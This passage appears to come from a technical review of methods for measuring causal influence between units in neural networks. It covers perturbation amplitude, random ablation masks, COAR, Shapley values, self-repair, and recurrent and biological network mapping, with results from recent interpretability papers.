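The KL divergence grows with the square of a small perturbation's length even when the scores respond linearly, so it starts flat in any smooth model. This plateau doesn't mean that the units have no influence. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) also measured how far late-layer activations moved. For small perturbations, this distance was proportional to the perturbation's length.

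Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported "sensitive directions", meaning that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim found that this comparison was flawed because both directions included subtracting the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. When they used differences between two other activations instead, real and random directions had almost the same effect, as long as the random ones matched the natural correlations between units. Heimersheim later wrote that he was less confident in the original result.

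Directions that did not follow those correlations had much less effect. Independent random signs produce such directions, so a layer may tolerate larger perturbations along them than along the directions of natural changes.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) extended the work to models with up to 7 billion parameters. They moved an activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output typically stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper with more training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. During one move, hundreds or thousands of hidden units switched between positive and negative input, yet the output usually jumped only once. Individual units' thresholds therefore poorly predict where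 the whole model's response becomes nonlinear.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The number of layers between source and target strongly affects how large a perturbation can safely be. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and their edges sharper with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Fixing the MLPs' outputs removed the plateaus, but fixing the attention layers' outputs had little effect. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so shared denominators aren't needed to produce them.

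Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether joint length determines when the response leaves the plateau. They used six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests they perturbed an early layer and found the angle at which the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two, and fitted the results with:

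(s₁/c₁)^p + (s₂/c₂)^p = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the perturbation's components along the two directions at the threshold, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts needed to reach the threshold along each direction alone. If p = 2, only the perturbation's total length matters once s₁ and s₂ are divided by c₁ and c₂. With a larger p, a perturbation that mixes the two directions has to be longer to reach the threshold.

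In Gemma-2-9B, random directions gave an average p of 2.03, while directions that represented concepts, such as gender or wealth, gave 2.42. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to be about 6% longer than a single direction. The paper suggests the difference may mean that models correct small errors while staying responsive to meaningful features, but it also considers other explanations, such as a general robustness learned in training. For random perturbations, the result supports using joint length as the measure of size. It is only indirect evidence for influence maps, because each direction was a pattern across the whole residual stream, not a single unit.

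Other results suggest that the response is linear over a wide range below the plateau's edge. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, perturbed a token's input in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the middle layers, the response grew as the perturbation's length raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a power of 1 would be exactly proportional. They found the same pattern in a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Rounding hid the effect of perturbations below a certain length. The model used 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. The per-unit size of 0.0016 calculated above would be only about three of these steps.

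Even tiny perturbations eventually changed a generated token, after which the text quickly diverged from what the model generated without the perturbation. An experimenter should therefore measure the targets on a fixed text, before the model starts generating its own.

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026), a linear model predicted how pushes at different layers would affect the output. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.995 in GPT-2 Large and 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2, and agreement stayed high over a broad range of push sizes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between first-order predictions and measured steering effects, although the predictions were too low in two places. These correlations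 are good evidence about the relative sizes of effects, but they would be just as high if every effect were smaller than predicted by the same factor.

### Choosing the amplitude

The experimenter needs a size large enough to exceed the noise but small enough to avoid curvature. The following procedure finds it with a few hundred runs:

1. Scale the perturbations to the network's natural variation, for example by setting each unit's size to the same fraction of its standard deviation across inputs. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly set the length of the whole perturbation to 0.2 of the distance between the activations of consecutive tokens.
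2. Repeat some unperturbed runs to measure the noise, t. For a standard error of s after N runs, a must be at least t/(s√N), even without cross-talk. A deterministic network gives identical repeats, so its limit comes from rounding, which a comparison with higher-precision arithmetic can reveal.
3. Draw about 20 random sign patterns over all the units that the experiment will perturb together. Run each pattern and its reverse on typical inputs at a series of sizes, doubling the size each time.
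4. For each target, calculate the slope, [f(x + d) − f(x − d)]/(2a), and the curvature, [f(x + d) + f(x − d)]/2 − f(x).
5. Choose the largest size at which the slope is still close to its value at half that size for nearly all the targets of interest.

When the perturbation is very small, noise scatters the slopes. As its size a increases, the slopes settle to a steady value, then drift once the perturbation is too large. In a smooth network the drift grows with a², so halving a removes three quarters of it. If the slope is 0.96 at one size and 0.99 at half that size, it would be about 1.00 without drift, so the errors are about 4% and 1%.

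A steady slope isn't sufficient evidence of additivity, because a target can have the same slope for any pattern at every perturbation size without being additive, however small the perturbation. One example is max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both sources at zero, which puts the target exactly on its threshold. Raising both sources by a adds 2a to the target, but lowering both by a leaves it unchanged. The curvature measurement detects this because it equals a for that pattern instead of shrinking with a².

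If noise is still too large at the biggest safe perturbation size, the experimenter can average more runs or, if rounding causes the noise, use higher-precision arithmetic. Perturbing fewer units at once may also allow a larger perturbation of each. Otherwise, the experimenter can exceed the safe size and report the map as an average effect of changes of that size. This is also appropriate when the question is about large changes, such as removing units.

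## Switching off random sets of units

The effects of small perturbations approximately add, but removing a unit is often too large a change for this approximation, so the effect of removing several units can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the target is y = max(x₁, x₂) and both sources are at 1, setting either source alone to zero leaves y at 1, but setting both to zero lowers y to 0.

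Now suppose the experimenter removes each source independently with probability one half. When x₁ is present, y is always 1. When x₁ is absent, y is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.5. The difference in means is therefore 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for x₂.

Both results are correct. The effect of removing one unit alone, which is 0 here, shows whether the network can do without that unit. Finding every unit that carries a signal, including spare copies, requires the average over random removals.

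### Average effects and Shapley values

Let f(S) be the target's activity when only the units in the set S are present. The effect of unit i against the background S, which doesn't include i, is:

f(S with i added) − f(S)

The average effect over random backgrounds is the mean of this difference when the experimenter removes every other unit with probability p. The choice of p is part of the definition. The table compares the redundant pair above with a pair whose target is the product x₁x₂, where both units are necessary:

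| Effect of one unit | max(x₁, x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Removed alone | 0 | 1 |
| Average, p = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.5 the two pairs look identical. Repeating the experiment at a second value of p distinguishes them, because as p rises, the effect of a unit with a substitute grows and the effect of a unit that works only with a partner shrinks.

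The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To calculate it, one removes the units one at a time until none is left, records the change at each removal, and averages each unit's change over all possible orders. With max(x₁, x₂), the first removal leaves y unchanged and the second lowers it by 1. Each unit comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

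The changes along any order add up to the difference between the intact network and the empty one, so the Shapley values do too, but averages at a fixed p generally don't. Suppose the target is the maximum of three sources, all at 1. Switching one off changes the target only when the other two are off. At p = 0.5 that happens in a quarter of the backgrounds, so the averages are 0.25 each and add up to 0.75. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1.

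A unit is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so about half of the comparisons behind a Shapley value are made with more than half of the other units switched off. In a large network, many of those comparisons are between two networks that no longer work. An average at a small p uses networks much closer to the one people use.

An exact Shapley value requires a run for every subset of units, which is 1,024 runs for 10 units and about a million for 20. For larger networks, the experimenter has to sample. Switching off n units one at a time in a random order takes n runs, plus one run of the intact network, and gives a single estimate for every unit.

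### Regression on random masks

Regression estimates the average effects of all the units from the same runs:

1. Choose the units, the value that will replace a removed unit, the target, and the fraction to remove.
2. Draw a random mask for each run, with mᵢ = 1 if unit i is present and mᵢ = 0 if it is absent.
3. Run the network with each mask on the same input and record the target.
4. Fit the target with b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ by least squares.
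5. Draw new masks, run the network again, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

For max(x₁, x₂) at p = 0.5, the fit is 0.25 + 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂. It predicts 1.25 with both units present (true value 1), 0.75 with one (true value 1), and 0.25 with none (true value 0). Every prediction is wrong, even though the coefficients are exactly the average effects. The new masks in the last step would reveal this error, which is a reason not to skip that step.

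*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) calls this procedure component attribution via regression, or COAR. In image networks, the components are filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. In transformers, they are rows or blocks of weights. COAR removes a component by setting its weights to zero.

Their target is an output of the model rather than another unit. For classification, it is the correct-class margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Each fit therefore gives one row of an influence map, for one input. The same runs could fill other rows if the experimenter also recorded later units. The masks should then cover only the source layer, because a target unit that is switched off has no response to record.

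COAR removes the same number of components in every run, which leaves the influences partly undetermined. Every mask then contains the same number of ones, so adding 1 to every w and subtracting that number from b changes none of the predictions. If there are two units and each run removes exactly one, the runs determine only the difference between their influences. This ambiguity doesn't affect the ranking, but a weak influence could end up with the wrong sign. Removing each unit independently avoids the problem because the number removed then varies.

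### How well the fitted models predict

Shah and colleagues tested the fits on masks that they had not used for fitting. For each input, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured margins across masks, then averaged it over inputs:

| Model and task | Components | Removed | Masks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
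| ResNet-50, large images | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 weight blocks | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

An additive model thus explains about 42% of the variance (a correlation of 0.65) when more than a thousand components are switched off at once. The rest comes from interactions and from errors in the fitted coefficients.

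On ResNet-50, the best alternative to COAR removed one filter at a time and added up the effects, but its correlation was only 0.34. COAR still did better with a fifth of its masks, or 20,000 runs per image, slightly fewer than the 22,720 removals that the one-at-a-time method needs. A larger budget therefore doesn't explain COAR's advantage. But the test removed 5% of the filters at once, and COAR was fitted to exactly such cases. The one-at-a-time values are still the right ones for removing a single filter.

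Some evidence suggests that the COAR estimates also hold near the intact network. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 whose removal should affect only pictures of chain-link fences. Removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy. They also removed 25 filters from another network, trained on images in which a blue square was a hidden trigger for the answer "airplane". This raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84%.

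### The fraction to remove

A smaller fraction keeps the network closer to normal but gives less information per run. If t is the standard deviation of the noise in the target, the noise contributes this much variance to a difference in means over N runs:

t²/(N p(1 − p))

Removing 5% of the units takes about five times as many runs as removing half of them to reach the same error from noise, and removing 1% takes about 25 times as many. In a deterministic network with a single input, the only "noise" is what the additive model leaves out, which usually shrinks when a smaller fraction of the units is removed.

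Shah and colleagues chose what fraction of the components to remove by checking how much damage the removals did. Removing 15% greatly reduced the accuracy of both ResNets but not that of a vision transformer, so the right fraction depends on the network. They also made two fits for ResNet-50, one with 5% of the components removed and one with 10%, and each predicted best at fractions close to its own. For ResNet-18, the fit used 10%, and the correlation fell from 0.74 at that fraction to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

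If the question is about removals of a particular size, the masks should be that size. If the goal is to measure the effect of single units in an otherwise intact network, p should be as small as the noise allows.

### Random subsets as a search for large single effects

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used random masks to find the units with the largest effects when changed alone. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on a different prompt, for example by copying activations from a text about Beijing and China into one about Barcelona and Spain. They again measured the effect on an output, the model's error in predicting the next token. They counted a unit separately at every token position, so a 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 billion units on a 1,024-token prompt.

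Their subsampling method changes each unit independently with probability p, draws a new pair of prompts for each run, and estimates each unit's effect by a difference in means. Kramár and colleagues show that, if units interact only in pairs, the expected estimate is:

the unit's effect alone + p × (the sum of its interactions with all other units)

In the max example, the interaction is 1, because removing both units lowers y by 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula gives 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, as in the table above. Kramár and colleagues call the second term a bias because they want the effect of the unit alone. An experimenter who wants the average over backgrounds would count it as part of the answer.

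The bias depends on the sum of the interactions, so it can matter even when each interaction is negligible. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 other units, interactions of 0.001 in the same direction add 0.1 to the estimate. Kramár and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for p, and found early on that larger values consistently did worse.

They ranked the units by each method's estimates, changed the top units one at a time to confirm their effects, and counted all the runs. In the Pythia language models, which have 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching, a gradient method, found the largest effects with fewer runs than any method based on masks. Attribution patching multiplies each unit's change by the derivative of the error, so it can fail where the response is flat at the starting point, as with attention weights close to 0 or 1.

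Subsampling is more competitive when the average covers many prompts, since every run can use a new one. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for such averages when the units of interest are whole layers, whose effects derivatives may estimate poorly. However, subsampling averages signed effects, so a unit that raises the error on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half gets an estimate near zero, although it matters on all of them. Averaging each prompt's absolute effect avoids this cancellation but requires separate runs for each prompt.

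They also used subsampling to look for units that the gradient method missed. They set aside the 1,024 units it ranked highest, masked random subsets of the rest, and calculated an upper limit on the largest remaining effect. That limit is trustworthy only if interactions among the remaining units are small.

### Shapley values in larger networks

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values in networks of very different sizes. The smallest networks recognised handwritten digits and had up to a few hundred hidden units. Their Shapley values measured contributions to accuracy, both overall and for each digit. The researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units ten times without regularisation, which penalises large weights, and ten times with each of two kinds of it.

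In the regularised networks, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 still left accuracy at 50%. More units contributed to performance, which makes these networks harder to analyse with methods that assume sparse influence. In unregularised networks with about 50 hidden units, just enough for the task, the average size of a unit's weights barely correlated with its Shapley value.

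The largest network was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers that each contain eight "experts", blocks of weights that the model selects from for each token. Dixit and colleagues estimated the contributions of all 256 experts to arithmetic, recognising five languages, and naming the capitals of 20 countries. One expert in the second layer stood out because removing it lowered the average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer made little difference.

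They then tested the arithmetic ranking on school-level word problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time:

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | slight rise |
| The 5 lowest-ranked | fell by 4% on average |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | fell by 14% |
| One of the highest-ranked | similar to removing the 70 lowest |
| The 40 highest-ranked | fell to zero |

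The ranking clearly separates important experts from unimportant ones, even on a task that was not used in the estimates. A cruder ranking might also have passed this test, because the gap between the top and the bottom is so wide. The collapse after 40 removals illustrates the problem with backgrounds. Many of the sets that a Shapley value averages over lack several of those 40 experts, and in such sets a useful expert may add nothing because the model is already failing.

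The experiment closest to an influence map used a network that generates pictures of faces. Dixit and colleagues estimated how much each of the network's 1,987 filters contributed to every pixel of 32 faces, treating each pixel as a separate target. Filters in the first layer contributed to whole facial features, and filters in later layers to edges and textures.

### What to put in place of a removed unit

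A removed unit still sends a value to the rest of the network, and the measured effect depends on that value. Shah and colleagues write that setting weights or activations to zero shifts the network's activity away from its usual range instead of taking the component out. Suppose a unit equals 5 on every input, and its target subtracts 5 to compensate. Setting the unit to zero lowers the target by 5. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing, which is more sensible because the unit carries no information.

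Replacing a unit's value with its mean can mislead too. If the value x is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, a target of (x − 5)² is always 25. Setting the unit to its mean of 5, a value it never takes, lowers the target to 0. Using the unit's value from another input avoids this problem because the unit does take that value.

However, a value taken from another input may give the later layers false information. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one unit's value indicates which is right. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the correct signal, 0.5 with no signal, and 0.1 with the opposite signal. The error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, is then 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Removing the signal raises the error by 0.59, while reversing it raises the error by 2.20. A value from a prompt with the other answer therefore makes the unit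 look almost four times as important as removing its information would.

Optimal ablation reduces this second kind of damage by replacing the unit with the constant that gives the lowest average error over the inputs. In the example, that constant leaves the model at 0.5. This error is never higher than with zero or the mean, so any remaining damage is less likely to come from a badly chosen constant. The method requires a separate optimisation for each unit, and the best constant can change when other units are missing. For a map between units, the experimenter also has to define the error, for example as the squared difference between the target's activity with and without the removal.

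Researchers can also weaken units instead of removing them. Shah and colleagues halved the activations of random sets of filters in ResNet-18. The correlation between predictions and measurements stayed above 0.75 for most fractions of filters between 1% and 40%, a far wider range than they could use with full removal. The estimates also predicted the effects of setting filters to zero, so for this network, halving many filters was a good substitute for removing a few.

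### Testing additivity in pairs

The direct way to test additivity is to remove two units separately and together. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, did this for the 15 highest-ranked MLP units in each of four language models, which gives 105 pairs per model. Their target was the difference between the average scores of two sets of tokens, before the softmax. For each pair they calculated:

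violation = |joint effect − effect of i − effect of j| / |joint effect|

On Qwen3-4B, the mean violation was 0.022, with a spread of 0.018, counting only pairs in which at least one unit had a clearly measurable effect. For these pairs, the separate effects predicted the joint effect to within about 2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the violation was 0.064 for pairs in the same layer and 0.259 for pairs in different layers. In the other two models, the effects of single units were too small to distinguish from noise, so their average violations, which ranged from 0.74 to 1.48, are not evidence for or against additivity.

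Liu and colleagues argue that the effects of two units in the same layer must add exactly. This is correct for the layer's immediate output, because the hidden units of an MLP don't feed into each other. However, later normalisations, attention layers and MLPs can still make the effects interact. Even in the last layer, there is usually a final normalisation between the units and the token scores.

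The pairs were also a favourable case because all 15 units in Qwen3-4B were in the last eight of its 36 layers, leaving few later layers that could react to a removal.

Near-additivity in pairs doesn't guarantee near-additivity in large groups either, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Suppose 50 units each have an effect of 1, and each pair has an interaction of size 0.044, about 2.2% of its joint effect. The separate effects add up to 50. If all 1,225 interactions are positive, they add up to about 54, which would roughly double the effect of removing the whole group. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1.5 in size.

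Liu and colleagues tested this on 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B and 184 in Llama-3.2-3B. Across 16 prompts, they compared the sum of the interactions with the amount that the single effects left unexplained. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.20, which they interpret as evidence that the interactions are noise and don't build up. But with 16 prompts, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.26, so these results are consistent with either no correlation or a moderate one. In the ResNet-50 result above, an additive model explains about 42% of the variance when 5% of the filters are missing. That result is more relevant to large groups, although it comes from a different kind of network.

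### Redundancy and self-repair

In self-repair, a later part of the network restores some of the output lost when an earlier part is removed by changing its own activity. Suppose unit a normally equals 1, a later unit computes b = max(0, 1 − a), and the target is a + b. Normally, b is 0 and the target is 1. Removing a raises b to 1, so the target stays at 1. Removing b alone also leaves the target at 1, but removing both units lowers it to 0.

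These are the same four results as for max(x₁, x₂), although b is inactive until a is removed. Removing only a suggests that it has no influence. That is true of its total influence, but its direct influence is 1. If each unit is randomly removed half the time, the average effect of a is 0.5. If the masks cover only a's layer, b can always compensate, and the estimate for a is 0. Masks can therefore reveal self-repair only if they include the units that do the repairing.

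Sometimes there is no such unit. In the Pythia-160M example from the discussion of perturbation size, only the final normalisation could change in response to the removal. In such a case, holding later activations or the normalisation's scale at their previous values would show the direct influence.

McGrath and colleagues measured the 70% restoration for whole attention layers. For single units, Kramár and colleagues examined three in Pythia-12B whose large effects the gradient method had badly underestimated. For two of these, the direct effect on the output was about 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, so later layers cancelled most of what the units contributed. Such cases may be rare, since the median ratio among units with any direct effect was 0.77.

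### Random masks as a training requirement

Parameter decomposition turns random removal from a measurement into a requirement. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which only a few components are needed for any one input. In the stochastic version, a trained function gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The program then multiplies the component by a random mask:

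m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a new random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may have any strength from zero to full. Training penalises both high importance and changes in the network's output under these masks. A component can therefore have low importance only if removing it together with all the other unimportant components leaves the output largely unchanged.

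If x₁ and x₂ in the max example were two such components, removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary. But if both had an importance of 0, masks of 0.3 and 0.6 would give an output of 0.6 instead of 1, and training would penalise the difference. One of them has to have an importance of 1, and the other can then have any strength. Since either one can fill that role, an importance of 0 means only that the chosen set is sufficient without that component, which may still have influence.

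The requirement covers every permitted combination, but training checks only a random sample. Suppose the output fails only when 20 particular components, each with an importance of 0, are all below half strength. Independent masks produce that combination about once in a million draws, so it barely affects the average penalty. A search for the most damaging mask is more likely to find such a failure.

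## Recurrent connections and the time of reading

In a recurrent network, perturbed units can affect one another, so an influence map depends on when the experimenter reads the targets. A linear network shows why:

x(t+1) = W x(t) + d(t)

Here x(t) lists every unit's activity at step t, d(t) lists what the experimenter adds, and W is the table of connection weights, with sources in columns and targets in rows. If the network starts at zero and the experimenter adds one pulse, p, the pulse first appears in the perturbed units. The activity is Wp one step later, W²p two steps later, and Wᵏp k steps later. If the pulses are independent across units, the covariance formula gives W from the activity one step after the pulse and W² from the activity two steps after it.

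Take a chain in which unit 1 feeds unit 2 and unit 2 feeds unit 3, both with a weight of 0.5. A pulse of 1 to unit 1 travels as follows:

| Steps after the pulse appears | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 has no direct connection to unit 3, so the one-step map gives zero for this pair. The two-step map gives 0.25, the product of the two weights. Summing the reading over time gives W + W² + …, where the indirect effect of 0.25 looks the same as a weak direct connection.

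Each entry of W² sums all the two-step paths between two units, so paths can cancel. If unit 1 also feeds a fourth unit with a weight of 0.5, and that unit feeds unit 3 with a weight of −0.5, this second path contributes −0.25. It cancels the 0.25 from the first path, and the two-step map shows no influence of unit 1 on unit 3. Loops distort summed readings even where a direct connection exists. If unit 2 feeds back to unit 1 with a weight of 0.5, the original pulse reaches unit 2 repeatedly in shrinking amounts (0.5, 0.125, 0.031 and so on). These add up to 0.67, although the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 is 0.5.

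### Clamping and additive pulses

Unlike an additive pulse, which leaves every path open, clamping blocks a unit's incoming effects, but only for as long as the clamp lasts.

If the experimenter clamps all the units for one step, as in the Neuromatch simulation, the next reading gives W. Once the clamp ends, the units respond to each other again, so a reading two steps after the clamp gives W², as it would after an additive pulse.

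The effect is different when the clamp is held until the activity is read. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, give the rule for linear networks with loops, once their activity has settled. The measured effect of a clamped unit on a free one is the sum of its effects along all paths that don't pass through another clamped unit. Clamping only the source therefore gives its total influence on the target, and clamping every unit except the target gives its direct influence. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (2012) notes that standard statistical methods are enough when every unit except the target is clamped, at least for networks without loops.

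The table applies each procedure to the chain and shows the measured influence of unit 1 on unit 3:

| Procedure | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pulse to every unit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clamp every unit for one step, then release | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hold unit 1 clamped | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hold units 1 and 2 clamped | 0 | 0 |
| Hold unit 1 clamped, and unit 2 in a random half of runs | 0 | 0.125 |

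The last value averages over runs in which the path through unit 2 was open and runs in which it was closed, so it equals neither the direct influence (0) nor the total influence (0.25). As with random removals, it depends on how often the experimenter clamps unit 2. Analysing the runs separately by which units were free distinguishes the two cases.

Hyttinen and colleagues show how to combine experiments that clamp different sets. The total influence of unit i on target u equals its measured influence with the set clamped plus, for each other clamped unit j, the total influence of i on j multiplied by the measured influence of j on u. With units 1 and 2 of the chain clamped, this gives 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the correct total influence of unit 1 on unit 3.

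Equations of this kind determine the whole map of a linear network, even if unrecorded causes affect several units, as long as at least one experiment for every ordered pair of units clamps the first and reads the second while it is free. According to a formula that Hyttinen and colleagues cite, 15 well-chosen sets of clamped units would be enough for 4,096 units. But each set would contain about 1,900 units and would still need enough runs to separate their effects.

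### Carry-over between runs

A recurrent network's activity can outlast a run and affect the next one. In a linear network, this activity is a mixture of modes, which are patterns that grow or shrink by a fixed factor at each step. If the slowest mode keeps 90% of its size per step, the fraction left after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. It falls below 1% when n exceeds:

ln(0.01)/ln(0.9) ≈ 43.7

The experimenter therefore has to wait 44 steps. A mode that keeps half its size per step needs 7 steps, but one that keeps 99% needs 459. Waiting doesn't work if a mode never decays, as in a network that stores a memory.

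Resetting is better where it is possible, because it removes carry-over completely. A program can save an artificial network's state and reload it before every run, but experimenters cannot do this with a living circuit.

Drawing a new random pattern for each run makes the leftover activity independent of the current perturbation. In a linear network, carry-over then adds noise but no bias. A fixed cycle of patterns would bias the map, because the same leftovers would precede the same pattern every time. Suppose the experimenter adds a random pulse every 10 steps and the slowest mode again keeps 90% of its size per step. About 35% of each pulse to that mode remains when the next one arrives, and the leftovers from all earlier pulses have a combined variance of about 14% of a new pulse's. Waiting the full 44 steps between pulses would remove nearly all of this noise but make the experiment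 more than four times as long, and that time is usually better used for more pulses.

The experimenter can also include past perturbations in the least-squares fit. In the chain, unit 3's activity is the sum of its own current pulse, 0.5 times the pulse unit 2 received one step earlier, and 0.25 times the pulse unit 1 received two steps earlier. If the pulses are independent across both time steps and units, a single continuous recording gives a separate map for each delay. The drawback is that with 4,096 units and 44 delays, the fit has 180,224 unknowns per target unit. Leaving out the longer delays reduces this number, but the omitted pulses then act as noise.

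In a nonlinear network, activity left over from earlier perturbations also changes the operating point. If the perturbations are applied in random order, the resulting map is an average over the states those earlier perturbations produced, and it may differ from the map of a network at rest.

### Slow measurements

Separating W from W² requires readings faster than the network's steps, and calcium imaging is usually too slow. It records many neurons at once by detecting the rise in calcium that follows a spike, but the calcium signal lasts much longer than the spike. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) puts the time scale of neuronal processes at roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a measurement that averages over 100 milliseconds would cover between 10 and 100 steps.

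For example, suppose a calcium signal keeps 95% of its size per step, and the experimenter reads it 20 steps after perturbing unit 1 of the chain. Unit 3 received an input of 0.25 at the second step, which has decayed to 0.25 × 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.099, by the time of the reading. A direct connection from unit 1 to unit 3 with a weight of about 0.26 would have acted one step earlier and left the same amount, so the experimenter can't tell from this reading which circuit is present.

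A long perturbation causes the same problem even if the recording is fast. If a light drives the same neurons for two steps, the next reading contains Wp from the second step and W²p from the first. Random assignment can't separate these two terms, because the two pulses are identical.

Maps from calcium imaging, such as Chettih and Harvey's maps of the mouse visual cortex, are best read as showing total influence over the period of measurement. Estimating spike times from the calcium signal helps separate direct from indirect effects only if the estimates are accurate to within about one synaptic delay. Electrical recordings, such as those used in holographic mapping in brain slices, are fast enough to show that direct effects arrive first, but they usually cover far fewer targets.

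### Unrolled networks

Researchers can avoid this blurring in an artificial recurrent network by unrolling it, which means treating each time step as one layer of a feedforward network with the same weights in every layer. They can then read, clamp or restart the network at any step.

For small pulses in a nonlinear network, the one-step map is the Jacobian at the current state. The two-step map is the product of the Jacobians at two successive states, so it generally isn't the square of the one-step map.

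In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) show how much the time of reading can matter. They trained networks to control an agent that moves along a track and has to stop in a reward zone. On half of the training trials the zone was unmarked, so the network had to work out the agent's position from its speed. They then changed the speed input for a single step. The network's internal estimate of position was wrong at first but returned to the correct value on the next step. A map read immediately after the change would therefore include an influence of speed on the position error that would be almost absent from a map read one step later.

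They also repeated the correction step after splitting the matrix of recurrent weights into components and keeping only the strongest. With two components the estimate didn't recover, and matching the original network took more than 224, so the correction depended on many weak contributions. Removing the weaker components' inputs to either of the two strongest quickly reduced the agent's success on unmarked trials to zero. An experimenter who keeps only the largest entries of an influence map could miss a mechanism like this one.

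### Designing perturbations to identify a network's dynamics

An experimenter who can record a network continuously may be able to estimate W from how each state leads to the next. The perturbations then also push the network into states it rarely reaches on its own. *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience* (eLife, 2026) develops this approach for a linear network with noise. It uses least squares to fit each step's activity to the previous step's, after accounting for the known perturbation.

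For long recordings, the estimation error is proportional to:

1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μₙ

The μ's are the variances of the network's activity along n perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). The smallest variance contributes most to the sum of 1/μ. If two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01, the sum is 101. Doubling the larger variance lowers the sum only to 100.5, but raising the smaller one to 0.1 lowers it to 11. A stronger perturbation therefore helps little if it only increases the variance in directions where it is already large.

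This explains why passive recordings can miss part of a network. In one simulation, a network had a lasting 10 Hz oscillation and a 40 Hz oscillation that soon died out. The passive recording contained so little of the 40 Hz oscillation that the estimates of the connections that produced it were wrong. A single impulse revived the 40 Hz oscillation and made the estimates more accurate.

Several simulations tested how to choose the perturbation:

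- In a network with modes at 10 and 20 Hz, an input that combined the two frequencies gave a smaller error than an input of equal energy spread evenly over all frequencies.
- In a network of seven nodes, the best single node to perturb was a hub with outgoing connections to all the others.
- In a test with five kinds of network, a classifier identified the kind from the estimated connections with 78% accuracy after a well-placed impulse and 24% without one, where guessing would give 20%. Passive recordings had to be about ten times as long to give comparable results.

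The first result is a reason not to use independent random perturbations at every step, because these spread their energy evenly over all frequencies. But matching the input to the modes requires knowing the modes. The proposed solution is to make a rough estimate, design a perturbation from it, and repeat. In a simulated network with 32 nodes, the error approached the theoretical optimum after a few rounds. Each round stimulated only one node, so the result doesn't show how to design patterns for thousands of units at once.

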